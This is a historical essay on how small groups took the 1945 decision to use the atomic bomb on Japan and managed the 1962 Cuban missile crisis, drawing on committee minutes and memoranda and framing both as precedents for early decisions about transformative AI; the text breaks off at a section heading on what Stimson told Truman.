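# Small-circle decisions on the atomic bomb and in the Cuban missile crisis, and what they suggest about transformative AI

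## The two decisions and the people who took part in them

In a small-circle decision, about a dozen people or fewer in effect settle a choice that has consequences for whole societies. Two American decisions of the nuclear age are familiar examples. Between April and August 1945, President Harry Truman, his Secretary of War and a few advisers settled how the United States would use the first atomic bombs against Japan. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and a group of officials chose the American response to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, when a wrong choice might have started a nuclear war. Congress and the public had no say in either decision.

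Both cases now interest people who think about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term refers only to the size of the effect, so it covers systems of any design, whether or not they resemble a human mind. Those who expect such AI suspect that the first decisions about it (whether to build a system, whether to release it, what to do if a rival is close behind) will fall to a few executives and officials working fast, largely in secret and without precedent. The atomic bomb is the obvious earlier case of a first decision about a new and dangerous technology, and the missile crisis adds an armed rival and a deadline of days.

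Whether "a dozen or fewer" is true of either case is partly a matter of counting, and the documents allow a count.

### The atomic bomb, 1941 to 1945

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs. These weapons draw their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. German scientists had achieved fission in 1938, and American leaders believed for part of the war that Germany was ahead. More than 100,000 people worked on the project, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). Hardly any of them helped make policy. Few people even at the top of government knew that the project existed, according to the Department of Energy's history of it.

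President Franklin Roosevelt kept the circle this small from the start. On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, told Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace about a British report that judged a bomb feasible. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told Bush to find out quickly whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and to come back to him before starting production. A Top Policy Group of five then handled broad policy: Bush, Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, and James Conant, the president of Harvard. In November a scientific committee estimated that a powerful bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that separating enough of it would cost $50–100 million. Bush sent the findings to Roosevelt, who replied by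 hand on 19 January 1942 with an "OK" and advice to "keep this in your own safe".

The circle was still small in late 1942. Bush addressed his progress report of 15 December, *Present Status and Future Program* (Bush, 1942), to Wallace, Stimson and Marshall. The same file includes recommendations that the President seek at least $315 million from Congress. In March 1945 a public figure proposed that outside scientists check whether the project was a "lemon". Stimson later published his diary entry on the episode in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947), with the man's name removed. Stimson had thought the idea "rather silly", and responded by giving Roosevelt a list of the eminent scientists already on the project, including four Nobel laureates. The list was evidence of the scientists' competence, but it was not the independent check the man had proposed.

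Harry Truman had taken no part in this. As a senator, he had accepted Stimson's refusal to tell him what the project was. He had been Vice President for less than three months when Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and he received his first full briefing on the bomb 13 days later.

In early May, with Truman's approval, Stimson formed the Interim Committee, a mainly civilian body that was to advise on atomic questions until Congress created a permanent one. Stimson listed eight members and, separately, a Scientific Panel of four physicists.

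| Interim Committee | Office in May 1945 |
|---|---|
| Henry L. Stimson, chairman | Secretary of War |
| George L. Harrison, chairman in Stimson's absence | Special assistant to Stimson |
| James F. Byrnes | Private citizen, sitting for Truman |
| William L. Clayton | Assistant Secretary of State |
| Ralph A. Bard | Under Secretary of the Navy |
| Vannevar Bush | Director, Office of Scientific Research and Development; president, Carnegie Institution of Washington |
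| Karl T. Compton | Chief, Office of Field Service in Bush's organisation; president, Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| James B. Conant | Chairman, National Defense Research Committee; president, Harvard University |

| Scientific Panel | Post in the project |
|---|---|
| J. Robert Oppenheimer | Director of the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs |
| Enrico Fermi | Associate director at Los Alamos |
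| Ernest O. Lawrence | Director of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley |
| Arthur H. Compton (Karl's brother) | Head of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago |

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) names the same eight and the same four. *The Interim Committee Report*, a chapter of an official history of the project, leaves out Harrison, although Stimson credited him with "the principal labor" of guiding the discussions.

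Non-members also attended the committee's meetings. Marshall and General Leslie Groves, the officer in charge of the project, attended several. On 1 June 1945 four industrialists came to say how long the Soviet Union would need to build comparable plants: George H. Bucher (Westinghouse), Walter S. Carpenter (DuPont), James A. Rafferty (Union Carbide) and James C. White (Tennessee Eastman). A second lieutenant, R. Gordon Arneson, kept the minutes. The *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945) for 19 July list only four members present, and five guests "by invitation".

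The Interim Committee had eight members, and twelve people had a formal say in its advice, counting the panel. Truman, Marshall and Groves make fifteen. That still leaves out the Target Committee, the group of officers and scientists under Groves's project that proposed the cities. "About a dozen" is therefore a fair description of 1945, but "or fewer" is true only of the committee itself. The circle had changed little since 1941, which is more striking than its size. Of the five men in Roosevelt's 1941 group, only Wallace was no longer involved. Three were members of the Interim Committee, and Marshall was a regular guest.

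Secrecy also limited what officials could say to each other in meetings. On 29 May 1945 Stimson met Marshall, the Secretary of the Navy, the acting Secretary of State and others to discuss what surrender terms to offer Japan. In his diary, quoted in *Four Days in May* (Malloy 2009), Stimson called the meeting "awkward" because the whole question would depend on the bomb, which he could not mention in front of some of those present.

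The main dates of 1945 are these:

- **12 April.** Roosevelt died and Truman became President.
- **25 April.** Stimson and Groves briefed Truman. Groves's written report, which Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, reproduces, put the first weapon's readiness at about 1 August.
- **27 April.** The Target Committee held its first meeting. On 10 and 11 May it met in Oppenheimer's office and drew up a list of cities.
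- **9 May.** The Interim Committee met for the first time.
- **31 May and 1 June.** The committee heard the Scientific Panel and then the industrialists, and agreed its recommendations on the use of the bomb. Stimson took them to Truman on 6 June.
- **16 June.** The Scientific Panel reported on proposals for a harmless demonstration.
- **4 July.** Britain gave its consent to use against Japan, as the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record.
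- **16 July.** The project exploded a test device in New Mexico. Truman and Stimson were in Germany for the Potsdam conference with Churchill and Stalin.
- **25 July.** The acting Army Chief of Staff sent the order to use the bombs.
- **6 August.** An American bomber destroyed Hiroshima.
- **9 August.** A second bomb struck Nagasaki. The Soviet Union entered the war against Japan on the same day.
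- **14 August.** Japan surrendered, four days after it had first offered to do so.

### The missiles in Cuba, October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft photographed launch sites under construction in western Cuba. The next day analysts identified them as sites for Soviet medium-range ballistic missiles, which could carry a nuclear warhead about 2,000 kilometres, far enough to reach Washington. Later flights found sites for a longer-range type that could have reached most of the continental United States. The Soviet Union already had some missiles that could reach America from its own territory, but missiles in Cuba would add to that small force and cut the warning time to minutes. They also put Kennedy in a difficult political position, because he had said publicly in September that he would not accept offensive missiles on the island, and Soviet officials had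 assured him that there were none.

The United States had a standing body for such matters, the National Security Council, which Congress had created in 1947. Kennedy had little liking for it. Stephen Plotkin, an archivist at the Kennedy presidential library, relates that as a senator Kennedy had supported a critique of its many committees, and that as President he preferred to seek advice from particular people whom he thought useful. When he learned of the missiles he called together a group of his own choosing, and only on 22 October did he give it a name and a membership. Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (1962) set up the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, to meet daily at ten in the morning in the Cabinet Room. The memorandum lists offices only. The holders were:

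| Holder | Office in the memorandum |
|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy | President, chairman |
| Lyndon B. Johnson | Vice President |
| Dean Rusk | Secretary of State |
| George Ball | Under Secretary of State |
| Robert McNamara | Secretary of Defense |
| Roswell Gilpatric | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| Maxwell Taylor | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Douglas Dillon | Secretary of the Treasury |
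| Robert F. Kennedy | Attorney General |
| John McCone | Director of Central Intelligence |
| Llewellyn Thompson | Ambassador-at-Large |
| Theodore Sorensen | Special Counsel |
| McGeorge Bundy | Special Assistant for National Security Affairs |

(Plotkin gives the chairman of the Joint Chiefs as Lyman Lemnitzer, but Taylor had taken over on 1 October. Bundy, as it happens, was the son of Harvey Bundy, the aide to Stimson who had found Arneson his job in 1945.)

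That makes thirteen members, including the President. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* refers to a dozen, which is correct if he is left out. It is harder to establish how many people attended any one meeting. Plotkin reports that another 59 people eventually had clearance to attend, but that total accumulated over time. One of them was Donald Wilson, deputy director of the United States Information Agency, who came in place of his sick chief. Plotkin calls him the last living member of the ExComm, although the memorandum does not list his office or his chief's. Other regular attendees whose offices it does not list include Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State who then held no office, joined the discussions in the first week.

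A larger problem with the figure of thirteen is that it dates from after Kennedy's central choice. He settled on a blockade at a National Security Council meeting on 20 October, two days before the ExComm was formally established. The memorandum shows who managed the crisis from 23 October onwards. There was no official membership during the week in which Kennedy made his choice, so one has to work out who took part from recordings and notes of individual meetings.

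The thirteen days ran as follows:

- **16 October.** Bundy showed Kennedy the evidence in the morning, and the advisers met twice that day.
- **18 October.** The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy at the White House that Soviet aid to Cuba was defensive. Kennedy did not reveal what he knew.
- **20 October.** Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an immediate air strike, and confirmed the choice the next day.
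- **22 October.** He set up the ExComm, briefed congressional leaders, and announced both the missiles and the blockade on television. His administration called it a "quarantine", since a blockade is by tradition an act of war.
- **23 October.** The Organization of American States gave its support, and Kennedy signed the quarantine proclamation.
- **24 October.** The quarantine took effect. Soviet ships that were carrying weapons stopped or turned back.
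- **26 October.** The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba.
- **27 October.** A second message from Khrushchev also demanded the removal of the Jupiters, American nuclear missiles in Turkey. A Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. That evening Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would go.
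- **28 October.** Khrushchev announced over Moscow radio that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

### Advising, authorising and carrying out

The people in the circle had different roles, which a head count does not show. Advising means recommending an option, authorising means giving the final approval, and carrying out means doing what someone else has approved, often with some freedom to decide when and how.

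In 1945 different people did each of these. The Interim Committee advised, and Stimson later insisted that its role was "entirely advisory" and that he had reached the same conclusions on his own. General Thomas Handy, the acting Army Chief of Staff, gave the authority to act in an order of 25 July to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific. Stimson personally approved the order. Malloy thinks Stimson almost certainly discussed it with Truman first, but Truman did not sign this or any other order to use the bomb. The order named four cities and allowed the first bomb to be used after about 3 August, as soon as the weather let the crew see the target. Further bombs were to follow "as soon as made ready by the project staff", so the attack on Nagasaki needed no new approval from Washington. The crew had set off for Kokura and went on to Nagasaki because they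 could not see their first target.

It is not clear how far the committee was meant to advise on the use of the bomb at all. Its official remit, as quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, covers wartime controls, publicity, post-war research and legislation, but not use. In *Oral History Interview with R. Gordon Arneson* (Johnson, 1989), Arneson recalled 44 years later that Stimson had said use was a matter for himself and Marshall to take to the President. Yet Arneson's own memorandum of 6 June 1945, which Burr includes in his collection, records the committee's decisions on the type of target and on attack without warning. The memorandum deserves more trust because it was written at the time. The two accounts may also be compatible, if Stimson kept the question of whether to use the bomb to himself and let the committee discuss how. Groves said that the committee existed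 less for its advice than to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. He represented the War Department in the project and had no great wish for supervision, so his account is not conclusive either, but the committee could have served both purposes.

In 1962 Kennedy's advisers argued over a blockade and an air strike. Kennedy chose the blockade, which he called a quarantine, and signed the proclamation, and the Navy enforced it. On 26 October sailors from two American destroyers boarded and searched the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter, and let it go on to Cuba. Truman had never sat with the Interim Committee and received its advice through Stimson and through Byrnes, his representative there. Kennedy chaired the ExComm, so his advisers made their case in front of him and had to judge as they spoke which way he was leaning. He sometimes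 stayed away from the early meetings for that reason.

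## What the committee papers of 1945 show

Arneson, the lieutenant who kept the Interim Committee's minutes, told Johnson in 1989 that they totaled about fifty pages. The Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb* lists notes for eight meetings (9, 14, 18 and 31 May, 1 and 21 June, 6 and 19 July), or about six pages each, although one meeting lasted most of a day. Arneson, who had been a unit historian in Cairo, knew that the meetings mattered and took care to report them accurately, but he wrote summaries rather than transcripts.

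Three other papers are useful: the summary of the Target Committee's discussions, the Scientific Panel's report, and a memorandum by the one Interim Committee member who dissented. Read in order, they show that the choice had already narrowed considerably before the Interim Committee discussed how to use the bomb.

### The Target Committee's criteria

The Target Committee picked sixteen areas of Japan for further study at its first meeting, on 27 April, according to *Target Committee Recommendations* (Derry and Ramsey, 1945). It rated Tokyo low because, in the words of its notes, the city was "now practically all bombed and burned out".

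The members met again on 10 and 11 May in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer presented an agenda of eleven items (Target Committee, 1945). Most were technical, such as the height of the explosion, the weather, and what a crew should do if it had to bring the bomb home. One member, Dr Stearns, had surveyed possible targets using three criteria. A target had to be an important one in an urban area more than three miles across, it had to be vulnerable to blast, and the air force had to be unlikely to attack it before August. Groves, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, explained that an undamaged city would allow the project to measure the bomb's effects accurately.

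Five places passed, and the air force was willing to reserve them.

| Candidate | Rating | Points that Stearns and the committee noted |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | AA | Industrial city of 1,000,000 and former capital; an intellectual centre, whose people would better "appreciate the significance" of the weapon |
| Hiroshima | AA | Army depot and port in an urban industrial area; nearby hills might focus the blast; rivers made it a poor target for fire bombs |
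| Yokohama | A | Aircraft works, machine tools, docks and oil refineries, so far untouched; the heaviest anti-aircraft defences in Japan |
| Kokura Arsenal | A | One of the largest arsenals, about 4,100 by 2,000 feet, with industrial buildings around it |
| Niigata | B | Port of growing importance, with machine tools and oil refineries |

The committee recommended the first four, in that order. It also discussed bombing the Emperor's palace and decided not to recommend it, but asked for information on what the bomb would do to the palace.

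Two aims appear under the heading of psychological factors: to have the greatest possible effect on Japan, and to make the first use spectacular enough for the whole world to recognise the weapon's importance. The second aim had more to do with the years after the war than with ending it. The group also agreed that any small military target must lie inside a much larger area that blast could damage, to reduce the risk of wasting a badly aimed bomb.

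The fear of waste is easier to understand given how weak these men thought the bomb might be. For the uranium weapon they considered explosions equal to 5,000 or 15,000 tons of high explosive. For the plutonium weapon they considered 700, 2,000 or 5,000 tons, and would have set the fuse for 2,000 for the time being. Burr puts the yield of the plutonium bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki at about 21,000 tons, roughly ten times this working assumption. The group planned to correct the fuse setting once it had data from the July test, but made no similar plan to reconsider the type of target.

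The preference for cities predated May. According to Malloy's *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'*, early discussions in Washington had been about a military target, and the assumption that the bomb was for cities apparently arose at Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944. The laboratory then spent more than a year working on a weapon whose blast would flatten light buildings. A committee that met in the laboratory director's office and asked where such a weapon would do the most damage was likely to list cities.

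Four copies of the summary went out, one to Groves, one to Captain William Parsons of Los Alamos, and two to Oppenheimer. Not even everyone who had attended got a copy, and Stimson was not on the distribution list.

### Four days at the end of May

The Target Committee held its third meeting in Washington on 28 May and chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. (The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* adds Kokura, but the minutes that Malloy quotes name only three cities.) The committee left the choice of aiming point to the base in the Pacific. It also decided to disregard the location of industrial areas, since these were small and scattered around the edges of the cities, and to try to put the first bomb in the centre of the chosen city.

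Stimson and Marshall knew none of this when they discussed the bomb the next day. Marshall suggested a quite different plan, in which the United States would first use the bomb on a purely military objective, such as a large naval installation. If that did not produce a result, the United States should name several manufacturing centres, warn the people there to leave, and only then destroy one. He wanted the record of warning to be clear because he expected "opprobrium" if the country used such force without thought.

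McCloy, Stimson's assistant secretary, recorded this proposal in a memorandum of a private conversation. It was the closest thing to a staged plan that anyone near the top of the War Department proposed that spring. On 30 May, Stimson obtained the Target Committee's list from a reluctant Groves and, with Marshall, refused to approve it, mainly because it included Kyoto. When the Interim Committee met the next morning, Stimson, its chairman, had just disagreed with the officers and scientists working on targets, and most members had no way of knowing that.

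### The meeting of 31 May

The committee met in Stimson's Pentagon office from 10:00 to 1:15 and again from 2:15 to 4:15. Marshall, Groves and the four physicists of the Scientific Panel attended. Stimson opened by asking them to think of the project as "a new relationship of man to the universe" and not merely as a source of weapons. He wrote in his diary that it might become "a Frankenstein which would eat us up" if the world could not control it.

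According to Malloy, the committee spent most of the morning on post-war questions, including whether and on what terms to talk to the Soviet Union about atomic energy. Burr's list of the day's topics starts with the stages of the project's development, then covers secrecy, the possibility of informing Moscow, and cooperation with "like-minded" powers. Bush and Conant had been pressing Stimson on such questions since September 1944, when they wrote to him about hydrogen bombs, a global arms race and the need for international inspection. They did not believe that America and Britain could keep a monopoly.

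The Department of Energy's account suggests that those present, despite some differences, roughly agreed that the United States should try to stay ahead in nuclear weapons in case relations with other powers deteriorated, and should protect its secrets for now. Most of them still accepted that another country would be able to build a bomb before long. They also discussed a free exchange of research for peaceful purposes and the inspections it would require.

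The committee discussed Japan in the afternoon. The formal sessions lasted five and a quarter hours, and the discussion of targets had to fit into the last two. If Burr's list follows the order of the day, those two hours also covered at least one other matter, the problem of "undesirable scientists". Arneson did not time the items, but the committee probably spent about a quarter or a third of the time on how to use a weapon that was about two months from being ready.

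The committee had some reason to spend time on the post-war questions. They were difficult, they were the part of its remit that nobody disputes, and the men who raised them were right about the arms race. But the decision on using the bomb was the one that could not wait, and the committee took it up late in the day, after Marshall had left.

### The demonstration, over lunch

The main alternative to bombing a city was to explode a bomb somewhere harmless to show the Japanese what it could do. Committee members discussed this over lunch, between 1:15 and 2:15, when nobody was taking minutes.

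Lawrence suggested it, according to the Department of Energy, and the others turned it down for these reasons:

- The bomb might be a dud.
- The Japanese might move American prisoners of war into the area.
- They might shoot down the aircraft.
- The new weapon would lose its shock value.

The department adapted its account from a printed history, *The Manhattan Project*, which gives the same four reasons, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Lawrence gave a fifth reason in a letter that Malloy quotes. He recalled Oppenheimer and Groves saying that the only way to stage a demonstration was to attack "a real target of built-up structures".

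Some of these objections are stronger than others. The objections about prisoners and the aircraft apply only if the United States announces the time and place in advance and the place is in Japanese hands. They don't apply to a test before foreign observers on American soil, and the United States was preparing a test in New Mexico for July. The fear of a dud applies to any announced explosion. It was serious because nobody had yet set off such a weapon, but it would have been weaker after a successful test. The loss of shock is an objection to every kind of demonstration, but it rests on a guess about how the Japanese government would react. The fifth objection rests on physics, since a weapon that does its damage by blast makes less of an impression where there is nothing to knock down. The same reasoning had guided the design of the bomb.

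It may matter that the fifth objection came from Oppenheimer and Groves. Oppenheimer had hosted the Target Committee three weeks earlier, Groves had its conclusions on paper, and both could speak about the practical side with more authority than anyone else at lunch. It is impossible to tell whether their view decided the matter. Lawrence's letter is one participant's account, written on 17 August, eleven weeks after the meeting and eleven days after Hiroshima, when he knew how things had turned out and had a reason to explain himself. The official histories compress the conversation into a few lines. There is no contemporary note of how long the talk lasted, who defended the idea, or whether Stimson and Byrnes heard all of it. Arneson's notes for that day do not show how the committee came to set aside its most important alternative.

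### From "much discussion" to a recommendation

Arneson's notes resume after lunch with "much discussion" of types of target and the effects to be produced. He did not record who took which side, only a conclusion that Stimson put forward and on which there was "general agreement". He did record sides in his notes for 19 July, which show which members wanted military officers on a future atomic commission and which did not.

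The group concluded that the Japanese would get no warning. Its two requirements for the target were in tension. Stimson said that the United States could not concentrate on a civilian area, but the group also wanted to make "a profound psychological impression" on as many of the inhabitants as possible. That ruled out an isolated military base, because many people had to live near the target. Conant then suggested a "vital war plant" with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses", which seemed to meet both requirements.

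Anyone who followed the formula literally would aim at a factory and kill the families who lived around it. The historian Barton Bernstein, whose view Burr reports, calls the formula an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing. It also misdescribed the actual plan, because three days earlier the Target Committee had decided to ignore industrial sites and aim for the centre of the city. Groves knew this and, as far as Malloy can establish, never corrected Stimson or Conant. The air crews eventually chose their own aiming points to damage the city as a whole.

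It is an open question why Stimson accepted the formula. Two days earlier he had been worrying about the burning of Tokyo, and for weeks he had wanted to spare civilians as far as possible. Malloy offers several explanations and acknowledges that the minutes are not enough to decide between them. The only bomb the laboratory had built was meant for use on cities. Months of fire raids had made such targets seem less exceptional. Stimson had got Kyoto off the list, and may have thought of the rest as a compromise. He could also believe, because of the words "war plant", that the target was mainly military. The last explanation seems the strongest because it does not require him to have changed his mind, although it does require that he did not ask Groves some fairly obvious questions.

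In his 1947 article, Stimson argued that the bomb had to shock Japan's ruling oligarchy. The quotations from the 1945 papers do not quite fit this explanation, because they concern the impression the bomb would make on the city's inhabitants. Malloy finds no sign that anyone discussed how that impression would lead the government in Tokyo to surrender.

On 1 June the committee heard from the four industrialists, who reinforced its view that the Soviet Union was between three and ten years behind in production. Nobody who spoke that day had been invited for his knowledge of Japan. Byrnes then moved that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without prior warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Most of this repeated the previous afternoon's conclusion, but the committee's agreement to the motion made it formal advice, and "as soon as possible" ruled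 out any step that might take time. Stimson took the advice to Truman on 6 June.

### The Scientific Panel and the meeting of 21 June

The idea of a demonstration came up again within two weeks, because a group of project scientists in Chicago had written a report in favour of one. The Scientific Panel gave its own opinion on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), which is about a page long. It opens, "You have asked us to comment on the initial use of the new weapon". Someone had therefore asked the committee's scientists about use, which is hard to reconcile with Arneson's later recollection that Stimson did not ask the committee for its opinion on it.

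The panel recommended that, before using the weapon, the United States tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that it had made considerable progress on atomic weapons, and invite suggestions for cooperation. It reported that scientists disagreed about using the bomb. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, hoped to outlaw atomic weapons, and feared that using them now would weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others stressed the American lives that immediate use might save, and thought it would also improve the chances of preventing future wars. The panel's four physicists leaned towards the second group, writing that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

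The panel's third point was that its members, as scientists, had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. This was honest, but in the previous paragraph they had judged whether a demonstration would end the war. That was a political and military question, because it depended on what Japanese leaders believed and feared. The panel did have special competence in the technical side of a demonstration, such as what an observer would see from a given distance, but the report contains nothing about it. Oppenheimer later said, "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan."

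Lawrence's name is also on the report, although he had suggested the idea at lunch on 31 May. He may have changed his mind in the meantime, or he may have given way to the other three. Only Oppenheimer signed it, on behalf of the panel.

When the Interim Committee met on 21 June, it accepted the panel's view and reaffirmed its own advice to use the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings. In early June it had also advised keeping the bomb secret until after the attack, but now, by the Department of Energy's account, it advised Truman to tell the Soviet leaders at Potsdam that America had a new type of weapon and meant to use it on Japan. This partly followed the panel's first recommendation, at least for the Soviet Union. The committee could evidently revise its advice when a paper gave it reason to, which makes it more striking that it didn't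 change its position on use.

### Bard's memorandum

Six days later one member, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, withdrew his support for an unannounced attack. He was not a scientist and had not been prominent in the discussions described in surviving accounts. In *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* ("S-1" was the bomb's code name), Bard (1945) wrote that ever since he had been in touch with the programme he had felt that Japan should have some warning, perhaps two or three days before the attack. His main reason was the United States' reputation for humanity and fair play.

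Bard proposed talks as well as a warning. He had a definite feeling that the Japanese government was looking for an opportunity to surrender. He suggested that after the Potsdam conference, American emissaries could meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the China coast. They could explain Russia's position, say something about the atomic bomb, and pass on whatever assurances Truman cared to give about the Emperor and the treatment of the nation after surrender. Bard saw little to lose. He thought that nobody in the country could judge the chances of success accurately, and that "the only way to find out is to try it out".

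The memorandum is barely a page long, yet it combines three things that the Interim Committee had kept apart or left out: a warning, Soviet entry into the war, and the terms of surrender. The panel's four physicists had recommended military use because they could not think of a demonstration that was likely to work. Bard thought that nobody could know what would work, so he recommended first making an attempt that would risk little. He did not address the objections from the lunch of 31 May, some of which would also apply to a warning that named the place. His plan was at least possible in the time available, since the conference was due in mid-July and the first bomb at about the beginning of August.

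The memorandum survives in the files that Harrison and Harvey Bundy kept for Stimson, so it evidently reached his office. But the government sent no emissaries and gave no specific warning of an atomic attack, and Truman and Byrnes kept any assurance about the Emperor out of the declaration that the Allies issued from Potsdam on 26 July. Stimson argued for such an assurance in July, but Grew and McCloy had been urging it on him since May, so the idea need not have come from Bard.

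The committee met twice more before Hiroshima, on 6 and 19 July. On 19 July, three days after the test in New Mexico, Harrison read out the cables reporting the result. The test had removed some of the doubt about whether the bomb would go off, at least for the plutonium design, and the weapon was far more powerful than the one the Target Committee had planned for in May. The four members present agreed that Stimson should congratulate Oppenheimer. According to the *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting*, they spent most of the session on a bill for a post-war atomic commission, down to the salaries of the administrator ($15,000) and his deputy ($12,000). They postponed discussion of Bush and Conant's proposal for international control through the United Nations until after Potsdam, when more members could attend. Bard was not present, and neither his memorandum nor the use of the bomb appears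 in the notes for that day.

### Options before the committee, and options elsewhere

| Option | Where it came up | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| War plant among workers' homes, no warning | 31 May, 1 June, 21 June | The committee recommended it each time |
| Isolated or purely military target | Afternoon of 31 May | The committee thought it would not impress enough people |
| Telling the Soviet Union before use | 31 May, the panel's report, 21 June | The committee first advised secrecy, then a mention at Potsdam |
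| Harmless demonstration | Lunch on 31 May, the panel's report, 21 June | The committee rejected it |
| Warning before an attack | 31 May and 1 June; Marshall and Bard outside the meetings | The committee advised against it, apparently without a study of its own |
| Changed surrender terms | Stimson's meeting of 29 May; Bard's memorandum | Not before the committee |
| Waiting for Soviet entry into the war | Army planning papers; touched on by Bard | Not before the committee |
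| Not using the bomb | No known discussion at a high level | Not before the committee |

By this count, the committee properly examined only one question, the type of target, and touched on the demonstration and the warning. The last row is Malloy's finding about the whole government. He knows of no evidence that any senior American official ever considered whether to use the bomb, as opposed to how, where and when.

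The surrender terms are the most serious omission, because others were discussing them that week. On 28 May Joseph Grew, the acting Secretary of State and a former ambassador to Japan, told Truman that the greatest obstacle to surrender was the Japanese belief that it would mean the end of the throne. McCloy urged Stimson the same day to drop the phrase "unconditional surrender". At the meeting on 29 May, Stimson agreed with the substance but thought the timing wrong. Marshall supported him, and the meeting ended without a decision. Stimson later explained that a concession during the hard fighting on Okinawa might have looked like weakness. Malloy doubts this, with good reason. In his diary, Grew attributed the delay to "certain military reasons, not divulged", but the fighting on Okinawa was no secret. The bomb fits Grew's words much better, because Stimson could not mention it in that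 company.

McCloy recorded that Stimson meant only to postpone the question of surrender terms and expected to take it up again before the bomb was used. But two days later the Interim Committee advised on use as though the terms were fixed. Stimson, Grew and the Secretary of the Navy returned to the matter that summer in a different body, where they discussed a draft warning to Japan. Minutes published by the State Department show that they thought the warning might bring about a surrender and that trying it would do no harm, which is close to what Bard thought. Stimson was the only man present who also sat on the Interim Committee.

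Soviet entry into the war is a weaker case. On 4 June General George Lincoln, a senior Army planner, guessed that Soviet entry combined with a landing, or the threat of one, might convince the Japanese that their position was hopeless. But he called the end of the war unpredictable, and the historian J. Samuel Walker, whom Burr cites, uses Lincoln's paper to argue that American officials were far from sure a Soviet attack would be enough. The committee might well have considered waiting and decided against it, but its papers give no sign that it considered the option.

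### Why the range was so narrow

The committee's instructions are part of the explanation. Accounts differ on whether they covered use of the bomb at all, but even the broadest version, from the Department of Energy, covers only the wartime use of atomic weapons and post-war atomic policy. In no version was the committee told to consider how the war with Japan might end. A body with that job would have taken up surrender terms and Soviet entry into the war almost at once.

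The agendas also shaped what the committees discussed. Business came to the Interim Committee through the Secretary of War's office, where Harrison guided the work. Stimson wanted to discuss the future of atomic energy, and the committee spent its time on 31 May accordingly. He could have raised surrender terms, which he had dealt with in the same office two days before, but he chose to keep them separate until he knew whether the bomb worked. Oppenheimer presented the Target Committee's agenda, and all eleven items presupposed an attack.

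The committee had three scientific administrators and four physicists to advise it, but no specialist on Japan. Its one State Department member, Clayton, handled economic affairs, and Grew, who did know Japan, was not a member. Secrecy also limited the military planners. According to an official U.S. Army history, the bomb never entered the strategic planners' deliberations. The officers who studied invasion and Soviet entry therefore had to leave it out, while the committee did not study the rest of the war. Stimson and Marshall were among the few who could have considered the bomb and the rest of the war together, and on 29 May they decided to wait.

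Byrnes's influence is harder to assess. He represented Truman on the committee and was about to become Secretary of State, so when he moved the recommendation of 1 June, the other members had reason to suppose that the President would approve of it. Deference to him could explain why they agreed so readily. A simpler possible explanation is that most of them thought he was right, since the motion largely repeated what they had settled the day before without his having to propose it. Bard went along with it on 1 June and gave Stimson his contrary view in writing nearly four weeks later, although by his own account he had held it from the beginning.

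## What Truman knew and what he decided

The Interim Committee only advised. Truman never attended its meetings, but he alone could have overruled all its members. Whether he did so, or knew enough to try, depends on a few conversations he had between April and August 1945, mostly with Stimson. The evidence is mainly papers that officials prepared for Truman, the diary Stimson dictated in the evenings, and a few of Truman's own notes.

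### The briefing of 25 April

Stimson and Groves each brought a paper to the President's first full briefing. Stimson's *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) was three pages long. In the first sentence, he wrote that he expected to complete within four months a terrible weapon that could destroy a city with one bomb. The rest was about the world after the war, and he did not mention Japan. He wrote that other countries would sooner or later build the bomb, perhaps in secret, and that controlling it would require rights of inspection nobody had ever contemplated. He ended by describing the select committee he was about to set up, whose recommendations would go to the President first.

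Groves's 23-page paper, *Atomic Fission* (Groves, 1945), was mostly about isotopes, factories, uranium contracts and secrecy, with about a page on how the Army would use the bomb. "The target is and was always expected to be Japan," he wrote, adding that the first members of a specially trained air group were about to leave for their overseas base. He did not ask for a decision. Neither paper offered an alternative to using the bomb, and neither named a city, since the Target Committee first met two days later.

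The meeting lasted at most 45 minutes. Groves recalled more than a decade later that Truman kept interrupting and said he did not like to read papers, and that Stimson replied that they could not be more concise. In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), the historian Alex Wellerstein finds it hard to imagine anyone digesting so much new information in that time. He is surely right about Groves's 23 pages, but his argument is weaker for Stimson's three, because the point about destroying a city comes at the very top.

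### What Stimson told him in May and June

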